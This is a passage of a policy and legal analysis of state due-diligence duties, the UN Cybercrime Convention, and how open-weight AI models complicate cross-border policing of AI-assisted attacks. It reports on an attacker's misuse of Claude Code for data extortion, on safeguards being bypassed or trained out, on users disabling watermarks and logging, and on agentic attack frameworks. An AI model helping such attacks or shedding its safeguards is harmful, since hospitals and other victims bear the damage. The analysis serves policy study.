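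The experts agreed unanimously that due diligence is a general obligation that applies to cyber operations, but they did not think it included a general duty of prevention. Under their rules, a government doesn't have to look for attackers before it has reason to know of a particular operation. This seriously limits the obligation when an attack takes minutes. A use pledge with a duty to prevent would go further than the Manual.

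### Which governments call the duty binding

CCDCOE's collection of official government statements lists 12 states that regard due diligence as binding in cyberspace: Australia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Australia's inclusion is a little generous, since its statement says only that a state "should" act. Austria, Costa Rica, Denmark and Ireland have since also taken the view that due diligence is binding, as did the African Union, which has 55 member states, in a common position in January 2024.

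Fewer states doubt that the duty exists, but they include the United States and the United Kingdom. They mostly argue that no such duty has yet become part of customary law.

| Government | Is there a binding duty? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| United States (2021) | Not established | It has not found enough state practice or belief in a legal duty |
| United Kingdom (2021) | Not established | States themselves called the norm non-binding |
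| Israel (2020) | No, at this point | Cooperation between states has been voluntary |
| New Zealand (2020) | Not yet convinced | Any such duty should require actual knowledge |
| Canada (2022) | Still studying the question | It expects states to act against significant harm they know about |
| China (2021) | Its wording suggests so | The duty protects "national security or interests" |
| Netherlands (2019) | Yes | The victim must suffer sufficiently serious consequences |
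| African Union (2024) | Yes | What a state must do depends on its capacity |

The United States denies that there is a general legal duty, but says that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address such activity". It doesn't explain the basis for that "must". The United Kingdom recognises the importance of practical steps within a state's capacity, but treats them as a matter of appropriate behaviour. Neither government mentions that a binding duty would invite complaints about the many servers in its own country that foreign criminals can hijack or rent.

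Israel gives the fullest reasons for doubt. In its statement, it points out that due diligence developed largely in environmental law, where a government usually controls or oversees the source of the harm, such as a power plant. Computer networks are mostly private and decentralised. Open-weight models are too, probably to a greater degree.

China wrote in a paper on sovereignty in cyberspace that "No State shall knowingly allow" its territory or ICT facilities to be used for activities that "undermine national security or interests". Most other governments refer instead to activities that violate a state's rights. A government could stretch "interests" to cover a foreign website that criticises it.

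Russia has no position paper in the collection. In the UN talks, it argued that existing law does not automatically apply to cyberspace and that states need a new treaty. Gronke and Steinbrecher list Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela among the sponsors of Russia's concept for such a treaty. Russia also held that nobody should attribute an attack to a state without technical evidence. These positions let Russia call for binding rules while rejecting many of the rules other states would apply to it now.

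Even governments that accept the duty disagree about how much it requires. Norway, Sweden and Austria would hold a state responsible for attacks it should have known about, while Ireland thinks states still lack a shared understanding of when it is enough that a state should have known. Norway says there is no general duty to prevent cyber operations, but Ireland would require preventive steps once a state knows of an identifiable risk. Austria goes furthest, because it wants every state to have at least a minimum of the infrastructure and capacity that diligence requires, and to tell the victim about an attack it discovers.

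Most of them require serious harm, though not necessarily physical damage. The Czech government cites serious consequences for Czech medical facilities as an example, so the hypothetical attack on a hospital would probably qualify.

Austria's statement also describes a case much like that attack. A criminal group in state A encrypts the files of state B's foreign ministry and demands a ransom. B traces the activity to A but can't clearly attribute it to A's government, and notifies A. A rejects the allegation and refuses to investigate. In Austria's view, A has broken its duty by refusing.

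Several of these governments think the victim could then take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that international law permits in order to make another state meet its obligations. France accepts countermeasures but rules out force. It expressly disagrees with most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts, who would allow self-defence in some cases where a private group launches a large-scale cyberattack and the state it operates from is unwilling or unable to stop it.

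### A patchwork of older duties

Coco and de Souza Dias think this argument puts too much weight on whether cyberspace has a due diligence rule of its own. They argue that states already have several duties to protect others from harm, each with its own conditions, and that these duties still apply when the harm involves a computer. *Cyber Due Diligence in International Law* (2022), a report from the Oxford research institute ELAC, similarly argues that states have a "patchwork" of duties to prevent, halt and redress cyber harms.

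The Corfu Channel duty covers acts that violate another state's rights. A second duty, best known from environmental law, covers significant cross-border harm even if the activity causing it is lawful. Human rights law requires governments to protect people under their jurisdiction from abuse by private actors, and the law of armed conflict adds further duties. Costa Rica's 2023 official position sets out largely the same duties and applies the second to non-physical harm.

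This is a good answer to the British argument. States may have called a norm on ICTs non-binding without meaning to cancel an older rule about territory. Canada says that its agreement to the norms does not rule out a binding duty.

The patchwork of duties is a weaker answer to Israel's objection. Courts developed the duty on cross-border harm in cases about smelters and rivers, and the claim that the law is neutral about technology is not enough to extend it to stolen data or disabled computers. The country whose hospital was attacked could plead two or three duties, but each has a different test for harm and knowledge, and the other government could dispute all of them. A pledge could at least settle which test applies.

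### The UN talks end without an answer

A UN working group open to all member states took up the question in 2021 and met for 11 sessions over nearly four years. Gronke and Steinbrecher count 44 states taking part in its discussions of international law at the first session and 73 at the last. Many states said no state should knowingly let its territory be used to harm others, but the group could not agree on the limits of due diligence or whether it is binding.

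The group's final report of July 2025 mentions due diligence only in a list of topics and in a sentence noting that states had discussed it and held diverse views. Several delegations at the closing session were disappointed that dedicated sections on international law had been removed, according to Digital Watch, a website that follows internet diplomacy. IISD, a research institute that summarised the report, says it also noted the need to keep AI systems and their training data secure, which has more to do with protecting AI from attacks than with preventing its use in them.

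The successor is a permanent body called the Global Mechanism. Global Partners Digital (2026) says it runs in five-year cycles, each with two two-year phases and a review conference, and holds one plenary week and one week of thematic meetings a year. El Salvador took the chair for two years at the organisational session in March 2026. Russia opened that session by disputing how the UN had handled the nomination and insisted that all decisions require consensus, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*.

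NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that the Russian delegation again pressed for legally binding agreements at the first plenary in July. The delegation also wanted to improve the UN's directory of national contact points, which officials can use to reach each other during an incident. The thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA.

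The Global Mechanism decides by consensus, so it is unlikely to declare due diligence binding while the United States and the United Kingdom doubt that it is and Russia wants a treaty instead. The directory may do more to help a hospital under attack, since it works the same way whether or not the duty is binding.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Governments made more progress negotiating over cybercrime. The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. Like the terrorist financing convention, it requires each state that joins to make certain conduct a crime, give its police certain powers and help other states.

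The required offences include:

- breaking into computer systems and intercepting private data;
- damaging data or disrupting systems;
- forgery, theft and fraud using computers;
- child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent;
- laundering the proceeds of these crimes.

Article 11 makes it a crime to obtain, produce, sell, distribute or possess a program designed or adapted primarily for breaking into, intercepting or disrupting systems, if the person intends it to be used for that purpose. It treats stolen passwords similarly. It exempts authorised testing and the protection of systems, so a security company can possess hacking software. The requirement that a program be designed or adapted "primarily" for attacking systems would matter a great deal for a general-purpose AI model.

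States can opt out of most of this article. They may reserve the right not to criminalise hacking programs at all, but must still punish trade in passwords and similar access data. Azerbaijan has partly opted out. Its reservation, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, limits criminal liability to cases of serious harm and treats minor cases as lesser violations. This partly defeats the purpose of a rule on hacking tools, which is to let the police act before any harm occurs.

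The treaty's rules on evidence cover more crimes than the ones it lists. States must be able to search computers, intercept communications, and order companies to preserve and hand over data. They must also help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country investigating someone who used an AI model to plan an attack with a pathogen could therefore ask another country for chat logs or cloud records, even though the treaty does not mention pathogens. Each state must keep a contact point open at all hours.

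### Safeguards and their critics

By its own terms, the Convention does not permit the suppression of human rights, including the freedoms of expression, conscience and association. It requires safeguards on police powers, including proportionality. Like the terrorist financing convention, it lets a state refuse legal assistance to a government it has good reason to suspect of persecution.

The critics mainly object that the police powers are compulsory while the details of the safeguards depend on each country's law. The definition of serious crime adds to the danger, because a government that punishes insults to its president with four years in prison could ask another government for data about a critic. A democracy would probably refuse, but one of the requesting government's allies might comply.

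*What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) also raises concerns about who will be allowed to monitor the treaty. In January 2026, states failed to agree on rules for the conference of member states that will review how the treaty works. They disagreed over the role of outside organisations, and some proposals would restrict mentioning the situation in particular countries. Such restrictions would make it hard for the review to put pressure on a country by naming it, as the Financial Action Task Force's grey list does.

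Supporters reply that most cross-border investigations concern ordinary fraud and extortion, and that many poorer countries have no other treaty under which to ask for help. GI-TOC, a research network on organised crime, sees the treaty as an opportunity for such cooperation. Russia and China are not parties to the best-known alternative, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001. That convention had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

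A treaty might also help with police powers, which lag behind criminal law. By the end of 2025, only 54 percent of states had specific legal powers to secure electronic evidence broadly in place, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*. A country without these powers may have made hacking a crime but be unable to preserve the logs it needs to prove that a hack took place.

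### Many signatures and three ratifications

Seventy-two states signed the Convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. The Dutch Treaty Database lists Canada, Germany, India, Indonesia, the Netherlands and Norway among those that signed in 2026. Propp (2026) writes in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* that the total was 96 by early December. The United States has not signed.

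The treaty enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification. So far only three states have ratified it, Qatar in February 2026 and Azerbaijan and Vietnam in April. GI-TOC had expected that reaching 40 "should not take long", given the support in Hanoi. All three states refused the clause that lets one member take another to the International Court of Justice, so nobody could use it to sue them as Ukraine sued Russia. Qatar also rejected the three articles on child abuse material, grooming and intimate images, saying they contradict Islamic law, its national legislation and values.

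Russia first proposed the treaty but has not ratified it either. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, the government plans to submit it to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations. Russia had wanted the treaty to cover extremism, subversion and "discrediting the authorities" as well.

States may reconsider it when they discuss a supplementary protocol in January 2027. Anjum and Abdalla describe proposals from Russia and China. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI, extremism, offences involving historical content, and any other unlawful act that uses ICTs and causes substantial harm. China's proposal would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. Under it, providers of advertising, technical support and payment services could also be liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using their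 services.

The European Union, Norway, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have urged restraint. Britain wants states to show first that the Convention falls short, and then that no other international agreement fills the gap. The same test makes sense for AI offences. Hacking a hospital is already a crime under the Convention, whether a person or a model writes the code. A ban on AI-made falsehoods would create a new crime that governments could easily use against their critics.

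### China's promise to answer requests

Two episodes give some idea of how governments behave when another state asks them to act against hackers. In September 2015 US President Barack Obama and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that their governments would respond promptly to each other's requests for information and help over malicious cyber activity. As far as their own laws allowed, each would help the other investigate cybercrimes, collect electronic evidence and curb malicious activity from its territory, and would report back on the results. Ministers would review how well this worked, and a hotline would deal with problems in handling requests.

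In the better-known part of the deal, both governments promised not to steal trade secrets through hacking for commercial advantage. That promise concerned their own conduct. The promise to answer requests was closer to a use pledge, and it had the advantage that a government could count the requests it received and measure how long it took to reply.

The ministers had met three times by the end of 2016, but the two governments published no such figures, so outsiders cannot tell how well the arrangement worked. The Washington Post reported in October 2015 that China had detained several hackers at American request shortly before the summit. That December, Chinese state media said an investigation had found that criminals, not the state, had stolen millions of US government personnel records. Many American officials had blamed Chinese intelligence. A promise to police private hackers may let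 a government close a case by investigating its own agents and declaring them private criminals.

### Russia arrests the REvil gang

In July 2021 REvil, a largely Russian-speaking ransomware gang, hit up to 1,500 businesses through Kaseya, an American software company. President Joe Biden then told President Vladimir Putin that the United States expected Russia to act against such groups if it received enough information about them, even if Russia had not sponsored them. This was very close to what the UN's experts had written that May, although the US government denied that states had a general legal duty to stop cyberattacks from their territory.

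Russia's security service, the FSB, raided 14 suspects in January 2022 and said it had acted on an American request. So Russia could find these people and had a law to arrest them under. Until then, it had probably lacked the will. Any later claim that it couldn't trace such a gang would be harder to believe.

Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later, and SecurityWeek reports that people began to question whether the suspects would face trial. Eight of the suspects were eventually tried, in two groups.

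In October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg sentenced four members of the REvil ransomware gang to between four and a half and six years in prison. *Four REvil Ransomware members sentenced for hacking and money laundering* (Paganini, 2024) describes this as a rare case of Russian gang members being convicted in Russia. The court convicted all four of illegally handling payments, but only two of using and distributing malware.

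The other four received five-year sentences in June 2025 and were released the same day. *Four REvil Hackers Freed After Time Served in Russian Custody* (Stahie, 2025) reports that they had already spent more than three years in detention. Their victims were mainly American, according to CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members*.

It is hard to say whether Russia met the standard the UN's experts described. It received a request, investigated, made arrests and obtained convictions, which is more than many governments do. Its failure to extradite the men is weak evidence that it fell short, because Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. But the FSB acted only after months of pressure from a president, and a smaller country whose hospital had been attacked could not count on the same response.

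The United States did convict one member of the gang, Yaroslav Vasinskyi, whom Jones (2025) contrasts with the men freed in Russia. Police arrested Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian, at the Polish border in 2021. Poland extradited him the next year, and in 2024 an American court sentenced him to almost 14 years in prison and ordered him to repay $16 million.

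## What open weights change for the police, 2023 to 2026

Russia's security service could raid the REvil suspects only because someone had identified them. Investigators usually identify suspects from records, such as who rented a server or who collected a ransom. A criminal who uses an AI company's own service also leaves records with the company, but may avoid this by running a downloaded model. How much harder this makes it for the police to identify suspects depends on whether open-weight models are good enough to be worth using and on which other records survive.

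### One attack by two routes

Suppose again that someone attacks a hospital in another country with the help of an AI model. The choice of model changes what investigators can find.

| | Closed model on a company's service | Open-weight model on the attacker's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An account, usually with contact details, a payment method and network addresses | At most a download record at a hosting site, among a great many others |
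| Planning | Requests and answers, for as long as the company keeps them | Whatever the software saved and the attacker didn't delete |
| Chance to intervene | The model may refuse, and the company can ban the user | The model may refuse, until someone trains that out |
| Way to the evidence | A legal order to the company, often abroad | A search of the machine, once the police know whose it is |
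| The break-in | The hospital's logs and network traffic | The same |

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described a case of the first kind in an August 2025 threat report. A criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services. The tool helped the criminal get into networks, choose which data to take and write extortion demands, some for more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, built an automatic filter to catch similar activity and gave technical details to the authorities.

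Nobody would have had that opportunity with a downloaded model. But the company's monitoring did not protect the 17 organisations, and the company could only ban the person, not arrest them. The same person could have opened an account under another name or switched to an open-weight model. Refusals are unreliable on closed models too. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers who had ten attempts could still get past models' safeguards about half the time.

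When an attacker runs a model on their own machine, the police lose both the warning and the link between the crime and the model. De Gregorio's *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that users can disable watermarks, which are hidden marks in a model's output, and keep their activity from being recorded. The 2026 edition of the safety report also found misuse of open-weight models particularly hard to prevent and trace, according to IISD's summary.

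That loss matters less for a cyberattack than one might expect, because the attack has to cross other people's networks. In December 2026 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation published about a hundred network addresses that it associated with AI-assisted attacks. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) also describes scripts on the attackers' infrastructure for guessing passwords and testing login pages. Investigators could learn all this without records from a model company. They still had to be careful with the addresses, because cloud companies reassign them, and an address a criminal used in October may belong to an innocent customer by December.

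Someone planning an engineered epidemic would leave much less evidence. They could question a model on their own computer for months without sending anything over a network, and the first outward sign might be an order for laboratory supplies. Open weights therefore probably hinder the police most when they most need to act early.

Many users of open-weight models, though, rent machines or pay a company to run the model for them. That company may see the same requests the developer of a closed model would see. But it may keep no logs or be based somewhere the police cannot reach, and a customer it bans can use the same model through a competitor.

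### Between two and eight months behind

Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by months, so a closed model gives the police, or anyone else, only a short head start. Estimates of the gap differ because researchers measure different abilities and because the gap changes whenever a company releases a model.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared.

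Other estimates of the lag are longer. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, puts another Chinese model eight months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its figure is close to the others. For hacking, the research institute Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch's newsletter, Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), reported the estimate in October.

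| Ability | Open-weight model | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days | Raschka |
| General, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 177 days | Raschka |
| General, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | About 8 months | Digital Watch |
| Hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Hacking, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | 4–7 months | AISI |

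All of these compare models that the public can use. Companies may have stronger ones in private.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) based its estimate on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short hacking tasks, the hardest of which would normally need someone with ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task. The second kind used simulated networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps to complete an attack. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

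The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, used the same network. On average, GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 and Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone gave it the target and a way in. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

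A second test gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did not take full control through any of them, while the best closed models did so through 20 on average.

The testers switched off the closed American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get versions with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the testers from using it for attacks. For a criminal with no special access, the closed models' practical advantage is therefore smaller than their lead in these tests, and Kimi K3, though weaker, could be more useful for some tasks.

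The open-weight models are also cheaper to use. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with an older Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI. For the price of one attempt with the Claude model, a criminal could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although more attempts don't always make up for a model's lower ability.

The gap may not stay this small. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had recorded, and it warned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would match them. Police forces might reasonably plan for a gap of less than a year, though it may turn out to be longer.

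### Building the worst version before release

Testing an open-weight model as released shows little about what a determined person could turn it into. OpenAI tried to estimate this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how its researchers retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on competition exercises in which players break into practice systems.

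The altered model still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be under its high-risk threshold in both fields. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than the open-weight models already available. OpenAI took these results as support for publishing the weights.

This design is good because it measures what an adversary might build. The comparison with existing open-weight models is less reassuring, because if every developer may publish a model slightly more capable than the last, small steps can add up to a large increase in capability that no one approved. The test also doesn't cover the much stronger models that other companies published in 2026.

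There is less public evidence on biology than on hacking, and the institute in London warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. In 2025 several leading developers added safeguards to closed models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Open-weight models have since overtaken those models in general ability. They have probably caught up in biology too, though this is inferred from their general ability rather than measured.

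A government that watched only chatbots would miss specialised biological tools, which design proteins or predict the effects of changing a gene. Many are small enough to run on modest hardware. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026: Global Risks and Governance Implications*, an article on the safety report's findings, 23 percent of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those are fully open source. Of 375 tools surveyed, only 3 percent had any safeguards.

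Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one safeguard that does seem to survive publication of a model's weights reasonably well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts relevant to biological threats, so their models never learned the material. These models resisted far more retraining than models with ordinary safeguards, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. However, the models were small, and they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search engine.

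### What attackers have been using

There is much more evidence about what models can do in laboratory tests than about which models criminals choose. Most of the alarming figures from late 2026 cover AI in general rather than open-weight models specifically.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) comes closest to blaming open-weight models directly. Its blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) is about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out an attack step by step. Security testers originally built them to find weaknesses in their clients' systems. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), and attributes their low cost largely to these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

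Illegal API resellers sell access to models that run on a company's servers, and these are often closed models. The NCSC gave no breakdown between resellers and open-weight models, so its account shows that attackers use open-weight models but not that most of them do.

The agency also did not find that AI had given attackers new abilities. They were exploiting familiar weaknesses more quickly and persistently, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The frameworks were noisy, so they were fairly easy to detect, though future versions may not be. Only three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported British officials as saying that the surge in newly discovered software flaws had not yet led to a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements concern slightly different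 things, but they suggest how recent the evidence is.

On 5 December, the FBI warned of the same sort of attack, saying that attackers had used AI against government, police and other critical organisations around the world since at least October. It called the technology "super intelligence" because an executive order requires the term (Skinner 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The bureau announced no arrests and named no culprits.

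Its main example is ARTEX, a framework whose source code was public. ARTEX is therefore open-source software, not an open-weight model. The FBI tells defenders to look for signs such as the word "artex" in web requests or several accounts appearing within seconds. These signs identify the framework but not the model behind it. The FBI also said in an earlier alert that state-sponsored groups used ARTEX, so not all its users were private criminals.

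In Japan, companies reported 166 breaches of personal data through unauthorised access in April 2026, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to a table by the country's Personal Information Protection Commission, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026). The daily rate in those 16 days was about five times September's. The whole of the previous fiscal year had 1,256 such breaches, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

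The commission's table does not mention AI. The link to AI comes from press coverage such as Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), which describes many of the attacks as AI-powered but does not mention open-weight models specifically. The figures are provisional and may count some incidents twice, because a company and its contractor can both report the same breach. They also leave out finance and telecommunications, so the real total could be higher. The way incidents are reported probably doesn't explain such a sharp rise, but the rise cannot establish that Japan, or any country the attacks came from, failed to police open-weight models.

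Some evidence points the other way. Boko Haram, the militant group in Nigeria, has used mostly closed AI models to plan attacks, according to a New York Times report that Semafor summarised. People who break the law still like convenient products. If companies become better at catching them, more may move to downloaded models, and the current mix of closed and open models would then be a poor guide to future use.

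### Hosting sites and rented computers

A government that cannot see inside a private computer can still look at the points where the computer's owner has to deal with someone else. Checks at each of these points catch only some misusers.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub have records of who uploaded a file and which network addresses downloaded it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, they must offer a way to report illegal content and alert the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. These duties rarely apply to a general-purpose model, which is legal to publish and which people download for many harmless reasons.

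The EU's AI Act mostly regulates developers. De Gregorio points out that it applies whenever someone makes a model available in the EU, for example on Hugging Face. But it exempts free and open-source models from most of its obligations unless they pose a "systemic risk". The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. These rules can make a developer assess a model before publishing it, but they don't help the police find out who uses it afterwards. US policymakers debated a ban on open weights in mid-2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

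ARTEX shows how little a hosting site can do once people want a file. GitHub stopped hosting the program on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, and publicity about the attacks may have attracted others. Still, the number could hardly have grown so much if removal had made the program hard to get. Removing a model may work slightly better because the largest models are far bigger files, but a single copy elsewhere is enough to keep it available.

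Rented computing is more promising for the police, because the most capable open-weight models are too large for most people's own machines. A cloud company knows who pays, which machines they use and for how long, but usually not what they are running. Checking would alarm hospitals and law firms that store confidential data there.

The police can at least demand the data the company has. Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. It also covers foreign companies that offer services in the EU. American law lets courts order American providers to produce data stored abroad. Both improve greatly on mutual legal assistance, which can take months, and speed matters because cloud addresses change hands so often.

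But these laws produce evidence about a suspect the police are already looking for, and don't require cloud companies to look for suspects themselves. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain large AI models. The proposal would not have required reports on foreign customers who only ran a finished model, or on any American customers. People can also evade identity checks by using stolen payment cards or hijacked computers, or by waiting, because hardware improves each year and lets them run at home what they used to have to rent.

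### DNA orders, criminal markets and payments

DNA synthesis is a better control point against engineered pathogens than any of these. Someone who needs made-to-order DNA normally has to buy it from a company, which receives the sequence, the customer's name and a delivery address before shipping. The company can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and check whether the customer has a good reason to want it. These checks don't depend on which model the customer used, if any.

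The law does not make full use of this advantage. Many of the largest suppliers screen orders voluntarily. A 2024 American framework told researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen. This put commercial pressure on suppliers but did not bind buyers spending their own money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise the framework. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. A supplier in a country with no rules might not screen at all, and a laboratory with its own synthesis machine might not need a supplier for short sequences.

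Screening software also has to keep up with biological AI tools. Researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* in October 2025 that some AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could get past commercial screening programs. After the software companies issued a fix, the programs caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Fortunately, the researchers tested the programs before criminals did. A use pledge would do more against engineered pathogens if it required every state to make screening compulsory than if it tried to monitor chatbots.

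Criminal marketplaces are a more traditional target for the police. They now sell ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill an attacker needs, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. De Gregorio mentions Xanthorox, which sellers offered on darknet forums in early 2025 as a set of models built for attacks and able to run on private infrastructure. The operators of such a market hold its messages and customer records, which police can get by infiltrating the market or seizing its server. Selling hacking tools is already a crime in many countries, and the new offences aimed at AI may extend that ban.

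Illegal resellers of closed models are easier to trace in one respect, because their customers' requests still pass through the developer's servers. The developer may see only the reseller's account, or a stolen one, but closing it can cut off many criminals at once. Criminals who combine an open-weight model with a free framework like ARTEX don't need the developer's servers or a seller, so the developer has no account to close and the police have no seller to infiltrate.

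An extortionist can download a model for free but must still collect the ransom and turn it into money they can spend, which leaves payment records. Banks have to check who their customers are, and since 2019 the Financial Action Task Force has asked countries to put similar duties on cryptocurrency exchanges. The e-Evidence Regulation excludes financial services, so the police need other powers to get payment records. Some criminals avoid regulated exchanges or use ones in countries that enforce the rules badly.

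Payments reveal much less about people who aren't after money. Someone who wants to shut down a hospital out of spite, or to start an epidemic, might buy only a graphics card and some laboratory equipment, which would look like ordinary purchases to a bank.

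## Lawyers apply the existing duties to AI, 2021 to 2026

No treaty deals specifically with private misuse of open-weight models, and no international court has ruled on it. Lawyers have asked whether the older duties to stop private harm already apply. The state where a misuser lives probably owes other states a duty, mainly once one of them has warned it about an attack. It is much less certain that the state where a company released the model owes any duty. Resolution 1540 partly settles the question for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, because it already requires every state to outlaw private attempts to make them.

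### Three states and one downloaded model

In the hospital example, the attacker lives in state A, the company that developed and released the model is in state B, and the hospital is in state C. The attacker probably got the model from a hosting site, which may belong to a company in a fourth state, D.

Under the older cases, a state's duty depends on its jurisdiction, its knowledge, its capacity to act and the seriousness of the harm. A, B and D each have jurisdiction over someone involved, and most governments that accept a duty would consider an attack on a hospital serious enough. The three states differ in what they knew and what they could have done. The Bosnian Genocide case showed that causation also matters, at least for compensation.

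| State | Knowledge | Capacity | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, where the attacker lives | Little before C's warning, but hard to deny afterwards | Can search, seize and arrest, if its police are good enough | Good for harm that follows an ignored warning, poor for the first hours |
| B, where the company released the model | Knows that somebody may misuse it, but not who | Great before release, very little after | Poor, because a stranger altered the model and chose the target |
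| D, where the hosting site is based | Like B's, unless someone reports a particular file | Can have the file removed and download records kept | Poor, because the attacker already has a copy |

C's best case is against A. A may know that some of its residents download models, but the Corfu Channel judges would not have inferred from this that it knew about one particular attack. Once C sends A the times and network addresses, A does know. If the attacker spends three weeks copying patients' records and A ignores a warning in the first week, A's inaction plausibly contributed to the later losses, but if the attack takes one night, A can only investigate afterwards. A could not excuse itself by saying that it had no law against hacking, because the *Alabama* tribunal rejected a similar defence from Britain.

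B could do most to prevent misuse before the company published the weights, when nobody knew who would misuse them. By the time C can identify a misuser, B cannot recall the model. Any useful duty on B would therefore have to concern the decision to release the weights.

In a similar dispute, the *Alabama* arbitrators blamed Britain for failing to stop the *Alabama*, whose purpose it knew, but not for the departure of the *Shenandoah*, which became a warship only later. A general-purpose model that a stranger retrains abroad looks more like the *Shenandoah*, while a model that its maker had tuned for hacking and advertised to criminals would look more like the *Alabama*.

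B can also object that nobody expects a state to foresee every crime committed with a general tool such as a laptop. But governments now have better warning about models than they ever had about laptops. British and American testers, for instance, published evidence of Kimi K3's hacking ability before its weights were due to be released. A government with that evidence could hardly call hacking unforeseeable. It still would not know of any particular attacker or victim, and whether knowing the general risk is enough depends on which duty C relies on.

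Several people may also act between the release and the harm. One may remove the model's safeguards, another may write the program that lets the model carry out attacks, and a third may use both, perhaps against software that the hospital failed to update. The attacker could also have chosen a different model, so B may argue that stopping this release would have changed nothing. The judges in Bosnian Genocide rejected that kind of argument, but they were interpreting a treaty on genocide. Even if their reasoning applies here, it would help C establish a breach but not recover money.

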